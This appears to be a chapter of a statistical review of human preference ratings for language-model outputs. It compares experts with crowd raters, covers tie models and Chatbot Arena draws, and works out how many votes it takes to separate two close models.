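The gap grew from about four points to 23, although the translations were the same. Some of the increase may have come from raters deferring to the rules, since the human translator wrote them. But raters were free to disagree with the rules, and a mistake like the one about the nurses is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

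## Can experts rank what ordinary readers cannot?

In the translation experiments, professionals noticed differences in quality that crowd workers missed. Stories and literary prose are a harder test because raters have no source text to check them against, and readers' tastes differ more.

### English teachers and GPT-2's stories

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with English teachers as raters of stories. The study used 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a Reddit user and another by a version of GPT-2 trained on such stories. It cut every story to at most 150 words. Three raters scored each one from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

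A different group of Mechanical Turk workers rated the human stories on each of three days. Another group rated only the GPT-2 stories, and another saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side. Three English teachers rated all 400 stories one at a time.

| Average rating | Workers, separately: human | Workers, separately: GPT-2 | Workers, side by side: human | Workers, side by side: GPT-2 | Teachers: human | Teachers: GPT-2 |
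|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 | 3.94 | 3.83 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.39 | 4.38 | 3.73 |
| Relevance | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 2.99 | 3.69 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw either only human stories or only GPT-2 stories gave them similar ratings. The small differences depended on which day's ratings of the human stories the researchers used for comparison. Teachers rated the human stories clearly higher on everything except grammar, which GPT-2 handled well.

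When workers saw the human and GPT-2 stories together, the gap between their ratings of the two was about two thirds as large as the teachers' gap on coherence, relevance and likability. Their relevance ratings for the human stories stayed about the same as before, while those for GPT-2's stories fell from 3.44 to 2.70. Workers who had seen only GPT-2's stories had apparently been judging them by a lower standard.

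Many workers also read too quickly. Amazon's records overstate reading time because workers often open several tasks at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions. For one worker, Amazon recorded an average of 360 seconds per story, but the true average was 22 seconds. Across the experiments, about 42 per cent of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human story and 87 on a GPT-2 story. When the researchers removed the fast workers from one day's results, the average coherence rating for human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, almost the teachers' average.

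We can't credit the teachers' better results to expertise alone. They read more carefully, and they had already rated 200 human stories when they first saw GPT-2's a week later. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most workers rated only one or two. Three other teachers, hired through a freelance site, also rated the human stories higher, so the result doesn't depend on three unusual people. But the experiment didn't test workers with the same practice, or teachers without it.

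The teachers' likability ratings also show that raters can separate two sources while disagreeing about individual texts. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0 within each set of stories, but the teachers rated the human set 0.73 points higher on average.

### Trained writers and general readers

GPT-2's stories had obvious faults, such as straying from the prompt. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested much stronger models against skilled writers. They recruited 28 people from leading American creative-writing programmes and paid them $75 per excerpt to imitate one of 50 well-known authors, from Virginia Woolf to Han Kang. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, the writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what to write. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received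 the same instructions.

The researchers made 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt. Three of the trained writers and 19 general readers with college degrees chose the better-written excerpt in each pair, without knowing who had written either. No writer judged their own work. In a separate task, readers also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation.

The paper reports preferences for quality as odds ratios: 0.13 for the trained readers and 1.82 for the 516 general readers. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds ratio is the odds of readers choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of their choosing the human one, so 1 means no preference and smaller values favour the human text. Since choosing one excerpt means rejecting the other, the ratio works out as

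odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

where p is the share of choices that went to the AI text. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained readers chose the AI text about 27 per cent of the time. The paper describes this as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, but 73 against 27 is less than three to one. General readers chose the AI text about 57 per cent of the time.

General readers must have given weight to different things from the experts, because carelessness alone can't explain their preference for the AI text. In Thurstone's model, adding noise moves a reader's choices towards 50 per cent but never past it, so noisier judges of the same quality would still have slightly preferred the human text. The general readers' preference was not unusual. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

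General readers agreed with each other much less than trained readers did. On quality, the paper reports a Fleiss' κ (kappa) of 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. This measure corrects for chance agreement and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Two general readers picked the same excerpt in about 55 per cent of cases, while two trained readers did so in 70 to 77 per cent, depending on how one calculates chance agreement.

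In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons readers gave. General readers most often praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Trained readers wrote longer explanations and quoted more of the text. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm of the sentences, and often objected when a passage explained what its details had already made clear.

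The experiment's conditions may also have widened the gap. Trained readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded general readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two excerpts could total 900 words, which most people need three or four minutes to read. Readers also had to explain each choice, which would have discouraged random answers but not necessarily skimming.

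### After training on an author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate version further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summary back into the passage. They left the passages that the human writers had imitated out of the training data.

Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with all three human imitations of the same author. The table shows how often readers chose the AI text for quality.

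| AI text | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o tripled the rate at which trained readers chose its text, and both groups now preferred the AI text. Trained readers judged it the closer imitation 74 per cent of the time, and general readers 80 per cent.

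Chakrabarty and Dhillon's paper has the same 28 writers, design and numbers of pairs, so it appears to be a second analysis of one experiment, not an independent replication. It uses 131 general readers. For each pair, it counts the majority verdict of three trained readers or five general readers. With prompted models, trained readers preferred the human text in 82.7 per cent of pairs and general readers in 44.0 per cent, a gap of 38.7 points. After fine-tuning, these figures fell to 37.8 and 31.1 per cent, a gap of 6.7 points.

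The remaining gap wasn't statistically significant, but with 90 pairs its margin of error is about 14 points either way. In the larger set of individual judgements in Chakrabarty and colleagues' paper, the gap was about 30 points before fine-tuning and 12 after, and the 12-point gap was significant. Fine-tuning therefore made the two groups' preferences much more alike, but general readers still favoured the AI text more strongly than experts did.

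The result also doesn't establish that AI writes better than experts in general. The human writers had 20 sample passages to learn from, while the fine-tuned models had all of the author's books. GPT-4o also corrected errors and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that trained writers may not be especially good at imitating others. Nobody compared the quality of the AI excerpts with that of the imitated authors' own prose, and 450-word excerpts are too short to show whether a model could sustain a plot.

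### Better judgement or dislike of AI habits?

Trained readers may have rejected the prompted text because they saw weaknesses that general readers missed. They may also have recognised habits typical of AI and marked the text down for them. Fine-tuning could reverse their preference in either case, by making the writing better or by removing the habits.

Their explanations support the first reading to some extent. In one GPT-4o excerpt, a man's weeks stretch out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Two of the three trained readers independently objected to the simile, and the third asked why technicolor would "unspool". Another reader can check these specific complaints about the imagery against the text, and clichés and strained images would be faults in human writing too.

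The results for Claude also count against the idea that trained readers simply rejected anything that looked like AI. The detector Pangram identified 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts, so it must have identified most of Claude's. But trained readers chose Claude's text 43 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's only 19 per cent. They may have been more familiar with ChatGPT's style, as were some of the frequent AI users who recognised AI articles, but that wouldn't easily explain why Gemini did as badly as GPT-4o.

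Chakrabarty and colleagues give more weight to AI habits. They found that trained readers were less likely to choose an excerpt with a high Pangram score, and that this penalty largely disappeared after fine-tuning, when Pangram flagged only 3 per cent of the AI excerpts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pangram scored nearly all the human excerpts close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI excerpts close to 1, so the score was little more than a label for who wrote the text. The odds ratio for the score is 0.13, the same as for the original comparison between AI and human writing.

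The share of each excerpt made up of clichés, a more direct measure, accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between Pangram's scores and trained readers' choices with prompted models, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. The three style measures in the analysis together accounted for about 25 per cent with prompted models. The rest could come from better writing or from habits that the researchers didn't measure.

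The two explanations also overlap, because a phrase becomes a cliché through repetition. A reader may find a "hollow ache" moving the first time, but not after seeing it in a dozen AI stories. Trained readers made about 26 quality judgements each and general readers about nine, so trained readers had more chances to notice the models repeating themselves. If they did, their dislike would be a fair response to the models' lack of variety, even though each excerpt might look good on its own.

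Researchers could separate the two explanations by editing the typical AI phrases out of prompted excerpts without otherwise improving them, or by adding such phrases to human ones. They could also ask readers to guess who wrote each excerpt after judging its quality. Neither paper reports such a test. In interviews afterwards, several writers were shocked to learn that they had preferred AI text, and one said she had thought she was better at recognising it. Another worried that she had looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier text over the more original one, much as general readers did. These recollections are suggestive, but the writers gave them after learning the results.

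Karpinska and colleagues' experiment shows that some raters can see faults that others miss, but it can't settle the question either, because it doesn't separate the teachers' expertise from their practice and attention. Chakrabarty and colleagues show that trained and general readers can prefer opposite texts, but not that the trained readers are right. Their two papers do establish that the size of the disagreement depends heavily on how the model was trained.

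### Agreement after fine-tuning

Trained readers' agreement on quality rose after fine-tuning, from a κ of 0.41 to 0.67, while general readers' rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. Two trained readers now picked the same excerpt about 84 per cent of the time, although trained readers chose the AI text only 58 per cent of the time overall. They evidently saw clear differences within many pairs, but preferred the AI excerpt in some and the human one in others. An overall result near 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the texts in each pair were nearly equal.

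This is the best evidence that trained readers can rank texts more consistently than general readers, even when recognisable AI habits are mostly gone. But the trained readers may agree partly because they had similar schooling. All of them lived in the United States, most came from similar writing programmes, and two told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that such programmes push students towards a particular style. Teachers elsewhere, or readers who love plot-driven fiction, might agree with each other just as much but rank the texts differently.

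Who labels the preference data can change which text a model learns to produce. The Bradley–Terry formula puts GPT-4o's prompted excerpts about 0.5 points above the human ones when applied to general readers' choices, but about 1.4 points below when applied to trained readers' choices. A reward model trained on the general readers' labels would therefore favour the GPT-4o excerpts, while one trained on the other group's labels would favour the human ones.

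The advantage of trained readers also depends on the model. The two groups differed by 43 points on prompted GPT-4o, 17 on prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12 on fine-tuned GPT-4o. These models all date from 2024, so the figures can't show how far apart the groups would be on today's models.

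## Do agreement and ties change when two strong outputs are compared?

The readers of literary prose compared a model's text with a person's. Preference data for training usually pairs two outputs from the same model or from closely related ones, so the gap in quality can be much smaller.

For its 2023 chatbot Llama 2-Chat, Meta had raters pick the better of two answers and grade the difference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in 14 batches, using newer versions of the model to write the answers for later batches. As the model improved, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply, while the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Meta attributed this to raters struggling to choose between two equally good answers.

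Meta also asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and it kept hiring new raters. The average conversation grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens. Some of the extra "unsure" ratings may therefore come from harder reading rather than better answers.

This objection applies less to Meta's final evaluation, because raters compared finished models on much the same prompts. Three people judged each pair of answers on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected measure called Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was towards the lower end when the two models won about equally often and towards the upper end when one was clearly better. In one of the even match-ups, between the largest Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, 31.5 per cent of comparisons were ties.

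### Seven raters and sixty pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested agreement on stronger models. It compared reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with models that lack this training. GPT-5, GPT-4o, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote stories of about 500 words from the same 20 premises. GPT-5 wrote at two settings, one of which made it reason for longer, so there were 60 pairs of stories.

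The seven raters were students of English or psychology, chosen from 70 applicants. For each pair of stories, they said which was more authentic, empathetic, engaging, emotionally provocative and complex, and which they preferred overall. They could not choose a tie.

| Comparison | Votes for the reasoning model, overall | 95% interval | Pairs in which an AI judge chose the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
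| GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (longer reasoning) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | not given | 98.3% |

All three intervals include 50 per cent, so the study does not establish an overall preference for either kind of model. The intervals are wide because they account for differences between raters and between pairs. If the 140 votes in each row had been independent, the margin of error would have been about eight points, and both GPT-5 results would have counted as significant.

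Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070 over the six questions and was 0.038 for overall preference. Two raters chose the same story 51.9 per cent of the time. Under the noisy-rater model, if everyone had the same idea of quality, this rate would imply a typical quality gap of about a third of σ between the stories, with each rater picking the better one about 60 per cent of the time.

The raters did find GPT-5's stories more empathetic than GPT-4o's at both settings, with 68.6 and 69.3 per cent of the votes, and both intervals exclude 50 per cent. Agreement was also highest on empathy, with an alpha of 0.186. An inconclusive vote on overall preference can therefore hide a clearer result on one quality.

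### How much agreement has fallen

Harel-Canada and colleagues introduced the five-part scale for these stories in 2024. Their raters scored 97 stories, some by people on Reddit and others by models from 2023, including many weak ones. The scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.60, which is the share of the variation in five raters' average scores that reflects real differences between stories. This figure is not comparable with an alpha of 0.070, because alpha describes individual raters, who agree less well than averages do.

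The 2026 paper calculates the same reliability measure for both studies. For an average of five raters, reliability was 0.60 in the earlier study and about 0.27 in the later one. For a single rater, it was 0.24 and 0.08, respectively.

Agreement still seems to have fallen a lot, but the change of format explains part of the fall. The earlier raters scored stories from 1 to 5, while the later ones chose between two stories, which does not record the size of the difference. If judgements are normally distributed, splitting them into two halves would by itself reduce single-rater reliability from 0.24 to about 0.15. On that estimate, roughly half of the drop from 0.24 to 0.08 comes from the format. The rest fits the paper's view that strong models' stories are closer in quality, although the two studies also used different raters.

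### The AI judge

The AI judge in the story study was a combination of language models that marked each story separately on the same five qualities. The researchers tuned it on the 2024 ratings, where its marks correlated with the human averages at 0.644. It gave the reasoning model's story the higher total in 59 of 60 new pairs (98.3 per cent), while 55.2 per cent of human votes went to the reasoning model.

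The gap between 98.3 and 55.2 per cent slightly exaggerates the disagreement, because the first figure counts pairs and the second counts individual votes. A judge that perfectly predicted the majority vote would favour one model more often than individual raters do. If each of seven raters independently chose the reasoning model 55.2 per cent of the time, it would win the majority in about 61 per cent of pairs, which is still far below 98.3 per cent.

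The AI judge might have detected a small, real advantage that was hidden by noise in the human ratings. This is possible for GPT-5, which people also leaned towards. It is less plausible for DeepSeek, because the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs while most human votes went to V3. The judge matched the human majority on only 30 per cent of those pairs.

Sentence length is part of the explanation. The judge gave higher marks to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences averaged 6.5 words fewer than GPT-4o's. The two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost the same length, so the judge must also have responded to something else. The judge's good record on the 2024 stories did not extend to pairs that were harder to tell apart. A developer who replaced the raters with it would have gotten almost perfectly consistent labels, many of which most raters would have rejected.

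### Agreement when systems are further apart

If small gaps between systems cause low agreement, the same raters should agree more when the gaps are larger. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked long, referenced answers to research questions, mostly in computer science. Each expert saw answers from three of six systems and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts judged every set of answers.

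| Systems compared | Two experts gave the same verdict |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |

The noisy-rater model predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The experts made 600 pairwise comparisons across 15 pairs of systems, or about 40 per pair if the sampling was even. The 17.8-point difference between 55.3 and 73.1 would then have a margin of error of about 20 points. Hwang and colleagues also chose the "best" and "worst" systems from the same experts' rankings. Systems end up far apart in a ranking partly because the raters happened to agree about them, so some increase in agreement is almost inevitable.

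The percentages also depend on how one counts ties. When one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner, the researchers counted a disagreement. Under a more lenient rule, agreement on all six systems rises from 55.0 to 82.9 per cent. The paper describes this rule as half credit, but half credit could not raise the figure above 77.5 per cent, so the researchers may have given full credit or excluded those cases. Either way, most of the disagreements seem to have involved one expert declaring a tie, rather than the two experts choosing different winners.

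### A model with ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie. In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended it by supposing that a rater names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold. As before, output i has a positive strength pᵢ. A new number θ, which is at least 1, sets the threshold:

P(i wins) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ)

P(j wins) = pⱼ / (pⱼ + θpᵢ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(i wins) − P(j wins)

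To win, an output has to beat a rival whose strength has been multiplied by θ. If neither output does, the rater reports a tie. At θ = 1, ties disappear and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

With θ = 1.5, two equal outputs each win with probability 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent, and tie in the remaining 20 per cent of comparisons. If one output is four times as strong as the other, it wins with probability 4/(4 + 1.5), about 73 per cent. The weaker one wins with probability 1/(1 + 6), about 14 per cent, and they tie about 13 per cent of the time.

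Ties become less common as the gap in strength between two models widens, but slowly. A fourfold difference, which is large for two competing chatbots, reduces ties by only about a third. A single tie is therefore weak evidence that two outputs are equal.

The number of ties also depends on θ, which reflects the rater and the instructions as well as the outputs. Equal outputs tie 5 per cent of the time at θ = 1.1 and 35 per cent at θ = 2.1. Real tie rates vary about as widely. In *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 16 paid raters compared answers from 32 models with those of one strong model. They could declare a tie if they saw no difference in quality, but did so only 4.9 per cent of the time. Visitors to public voting sites declare ties in 30 to 40 per cent of comparisons. Paid raters may feel obliged to find a winner, so the higher rate on those sites doesn't mean that several times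 as many answers there are equally good.

### Do draws show that two models are equal?

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Two papers that use its votes to examine when draws occur seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties were more common between closely matched models. The analysis covered pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. A pair's preference margin is the share of decisive votes for one model minus one half, so a margin of 0.10 means a 60 to 40 split. The median tie rate was 11.4 per cent over all pairs, but 21.1 per cent among pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less, which also need the most votes to separate. The correlation between margin and tie rate was −0.575.

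Lee's main analysis has only 34 well-sampled pairs, and six of them have margins that small. The correlation of −0.575 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.77 to −0.29, so the relation is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

Discarding ties, as Lee does in most of the paper, also makes close models look further apart. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side shrinks the margin from δ to δ × (1 − tie rate). In Lee's data, this lowers the margin at the tenth percentile from 0.133 to 0.105, as a tie rate of 21 per cent would.

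Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether draws indicate how close two models are. They sorted 106,000 comparisons by the difference between the models' ratings. Draws were about equally common at almost every difference. They were slightly rarer only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

The question had more effect on whether voters declared a tie. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. On the most subjective questions, voters were more likely than usual to pick a winner.

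They also tested whether draws help to predict later votes. Most rating systems treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equal, so they lower the higher rating and raise the lower one. Skipping these updates raised prediction accuracy by 0.5 to 3 per cent in relative terms, depending on the rating system. For example, the accuracy of Elo ratings on one dataset rose from 43.9 to 45.0 per cent. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

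### How both results could be right

The papers use different units of analysis. Lee gives each pair of models one data point, an average over hundreds of questions, so the effect of easy and hard questions largely cancels out. Tang and colleagues count single comparisons, where the particular question matters a lot. Suppose half of all comparisons come from close pairs that tie 21 per cent of the time, and half from other pairs that tie 11 per cent. Over single comparisons, the correlation between closeness and ties would be only about 0.13, even though close pairs tie almost twice as often.

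But this can't fully explain the conflict. Tang and colleagues compared the draw rates of whole groups of comparisons, and that method would still show a ratio of nearly two in this example.

The range of gaps is probably more important. In Lee's median pair, the stronger model won about 82 per cent of decisive votes. In the text data of Tang and colleagues, the ratings predicted the winner of only 61 or 62 per cent of decisive votes, which suggests that most of the models were much closer together. The Rao–Kupper model shows how little draws should vary over such a narrow range:

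| Stronger output's share of decisive votes | Ties at θ = 1.5 | Ties at θ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 62% | 19% | 34% |
| 75% | 16% | 31% |
| 82% | 14% | 27% |

At θ = 1.5, the model roughly matches Lee's median tie rates of 21 per cent for close pairs and 11 per cent overall. At θ = 2.1, it gives about as many ties as Tang and colleagues found, and predicts almost the same tie rate for equal models as for a 62 to 38 split. Their nearly flat result is therefore compatible with a real link between closeness and ties. It also explains why rating systems lose so little by ignoring ties.

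The two papers may also have counted different things as ties. Chatbot Arena's voters could declare a tie or say that both answers were bad, and neither paper states how it treated "both bad" votes. The large difference in tie rates, 11.4 per cent against 30 to 40, would make sense if only Tang and colleagues counted those votes as ties. Including them could also weaken the pattern. If they made up 20 per cent of votes for every pair of models, Lee's rates of 21 and 11 per cent would become 41 and 31, and their ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.3. However, including "both bad" votes should make draws more common on hard questions, and Tang and colleagues found no such increase.

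For preference data, it is more useful to distinguish between models and outputs, because ratings describe models while raters compare outputs. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will give equally good answers. A draw is then the right verdict, but it is almost no evidence about the two models' ratings. Two models with the same rating can also give very different answers to a request for a poem. Tang and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat draws as evidence that two models are equal, but it doesn't show that voters declare draws when one answer is visibly better.

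### No difference, different tastes or carelessness

Low agreement can mean that raters see no difference, that their tastes differ or that they are not paying attention. One round of forced choices can look much the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence:

| Cause | The same rater judges the same pair again | Raters may declare a tie | One output is plainly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
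| No perceptible difference | Often changes the verdict | Many ties | Raters agree |
| Different tastes | Mostly repeats the verdict | Few ties | Raters mostly agree |
| Carelessness | Often changes the verdict | Depends on the rater's habits | Raters often miss it |

The story study favours different tastes as the explanation for disagreement between raters, and some of its evidence is strong. One rater chose the reasoning model's story in 80 per cent of the 60 pairs. The study randomised the order of the stories, so someone clicking without reading would almost never reach that figure. This rater must have noticed a difference between the two kinds of story. Another rater chose the reasoning model's story in only 36.7 per cent of pairs.

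The written comments are consistent with this. In one pair, one rater preferred a story for its straightforward account of the stages of life, while another preferred the other story because it went deeper into the main character.

Other checks in the paper are less convincing. For six of the seven raters, the overall choice agreed well with their choice on at least one of the five qualities, which the paper says random answers would not produce. But a careless rater who picked a story at random and then chose it on every question would also show excellent agreement. All seven raters agreed on three of the 60 pairs, which the paper takes as a sign that they recognised clear differences. If all seven were guessing, they would have a one in 64 chance of agreeing on any given pair, so they would agree on about one of the 60 pairs on average, and on three or more about 7 per cent of the time.

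The fastest rater took a median of 108 seconds to read each pair, about 1,000 words, and answer six questions. The authors kept this rater's answers because the rater was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because removing the answers changed the results by less than two points. However, removing a rater who guessed would also barely change a result already close to 50 per cent.

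Going by the median figures from the paper's statistical model, about 7 per cent of the variation in votes comes from differences between pairs that all raters responded to, and about 10 per cent from individual raters' general leaning towards one kind of model. The other 80 per cent or so combines each rater's reaction to particular stories with noise. The researchers would have had to show raters some pairs twice to separate these, but no rater read the same story twice. Different tastes are therefore clearly part of the explanation, though they may not be the largest part.

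Lyu and colleagues provide better evidence against carelessness as an explanation, at least for some tasks. Their raters had to get nine of ten easy comparisons right to take part, and spent an average of three minutes on each judgement. The same raters agreed less on open-ended tasks than on tasks with checkable answers. One rater's verdict matched the most common verdict of three others 74.3 per cent of the time on reasoning about numbers and 62.6 per cent of the time on brainstorming. Inattention should have lowered agreement on both. The researchers conclude that people apply different standards to open-ended answers. Ties were also rare, which supports this conclusion because raters who saw no difference could have said so.

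Experts also differ in which qualities they value most. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one expert's preferences mostly followed how relevant and complete an answer was, while another gave much more weight to whether references supported its claims. More time or training would not necessarily make them agree.

### What forced choice hides

Many preference datasets don't let raters declare a tie, so even a rater who sees no difference has to pick a winner. In the Rao–Kupper model, this amounts to setting θ to 1.

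Suppose 100 people judge a pair of answers, and 56 choose the first. All 100 might have had a definite preference. Or 30 might have found the first answer better and 18 the second, while the other 52 saw no difference and split evenly. Both cases are recorded as 56 votes to 44. If people could choose a tie, the first case would still be 56 to 44, but the second would be 30 to 18 with 52 ties.

Agreement figures are just as ambiguous. The story study acknowledges that forcing raters to choose may have recorded indifference as preference, so nobody can tell how many of the 420 overall votes came from raters who would have called the stories equal.

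Some raters will use a tie option to avoid a difficult decision. Meta's 2023 method was a compromise in which raters always had to choose an answer but could mark the choice as "negligibly better / unsure". That label doesn't separate a faint preference from no preference, but it lets a developer find the doubtful choices later, which is impossible if the dataset records only the winner.

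## How many judgements does it take to separate two strong models?

When two models are close in quality, a small sample of votes can easily favour the wrong one or show no clear winner. The number of votes a researcher needs depends mainly on how strongly raters prefer the better model.

### The sample-size rule

Suppose raters compare two models n times, leaving ties aside, and each vote goes to the better model with probability 0.5 + δ, where δ is the preference margin. If the votes are independent, the better model's share of the votes will average 0.5 + δ, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n across samples.

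Testing at the 5 per cent level means accepting a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference between two equal models. To count as significant, the share must be at least 1.96 standard deviations from one half. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 90 per cent power, the expected share has to lie another 1.28 standard deviations past the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity falls further than that below its average only 10 per cent of the time. This gives

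δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

| True win rate | Margin δ | Decisive votes for 90% power | Power with 500 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | almost 100% |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | 77% |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 | 15% |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed to separate two models. Only decisive votes count, and Lee found a tie rate of about 21 per cent among close pairs. At that rate, it would take about 925 comparisons to get 731 decisive votes.

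Significant results from small samples also exaggerate a model's lead. With 100 votes, a model with a true win rate of 56 per cent would reach significance only about 22 per cent of the time. Because it would need at least 60 of the votes, every significant result in its favour would overstate its lead. A non-significant result wouldn't show that the models are equal, since showing that requires an equivalence test.

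Lee recommends collecting 30 to 100 votes first, to estimate the margin. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56 per cent, and the rule gives a requirement of 731 votes. But the 95 per cent interval around that win rate runs from about 42 to 70 per cent, so the models could be equal, or far enough apart for 66 votes to be enough. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest difference worth detecting and plan for that.

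### How close the models are

Six of the 34 pairs of chatbots in Lee's main analysis, or 17.6 per cent, had a margin of 0.10 or less. The median margin among these close pairs was 0.072, and it takes about 500 votes to separate two chatbots at that margin. With so few pairs, the true share of close ones could be anywhere from about 8 to 34 per cent.

Lee also found close pairs in other fields. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs that two models have written, 41 per cent of 66 pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less. Lee suggests that voters also care about qualities a successful run doesn't show, such as readability. For images, the share was 14.2 per cent of 5,016 comparisons, each between two image generators on a single prompt. These two figures are less reliable than the one for chatbots, because Lee required only ten decisive votes per comparison, instead of 200. A model with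 a true win rate of 70 per cent will get four to six votes out of ten about a third of the time, which makes the pair look close.

Today's leading chatbots are much closer in strength than most of the pairs Lee studied. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a seven-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.0 per cent. Confirming that lead would take about 26,000 decisive votes between the two models. Arena also uses their matches against other models, but those are less informative. With those matches alone, each of the two would need roughly 52,000 votes against opponents of similar strength. The tenth-placed model was 26 points behind the leader, which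 corresponds to a win rate of 53.7 per cent for the leader and would take about 1,900 direct votes to confirm.

Arena publishes margins of error with its ratings. In one recent table, the first model had 1,526 points, give or take 10, and the second had 1,522, give or take 5. Either could have ranked anywhere from first to third, and the seventh-place model could have ranked anywhere from third to fourteenth.

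### Choosing the prompts

A researcher who can't afford more votes might use only the prompts that show the difference between the models most clearly. This helps only if the better model's win rate varies by kind of prompt. If it wins 56 per cent of votes on every kind, the researcher needs 731 votes whichever prompts they pick. But suppose it wins 74 per cent on coding prompts, which make up a quarter of the total, and 50 per cent on the rest. The overall win rate is again 56 per cent, but about 46 votes on coding prompts alone would reveal a difference.

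Lee calls the signal diffuse in the first case and concentrated in the second. The information in a vote grows with δ², so when δ is similar everywhere, no prompt is much more informative than another. Lee proves that when a researcher doesn't know where the signal lies, no other sampling method can improve on the worst case of proportional sampling by more than a constant factor. Looking for the most informative prompts also uses votes, because the researcher has to test every type before dropping any.

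Lee resampled existing votes to test a two-stage method, which tries all types of prompt and then concentrates on the most promising. On Chatbot Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as language, the method didn't help on average and sometimes reduced power. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 curated questions, it raised average power from 6.7 to 8.1 per cent over 15 pairs of models. Both figures are barely above 5 per cent, the rate at which the test would find a difference between two equal models.

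Choosing good prompts before the vote can do more, because the designer doesn't have to rely on noisy votes to find them. In samples of 50 votes, the typical MT-Bench result was 6.6 standard errors from an even split, compared with 3.9 for Chatbot Arena. Lee attributes this to more consistent preferences on MT-Bench, since win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena.

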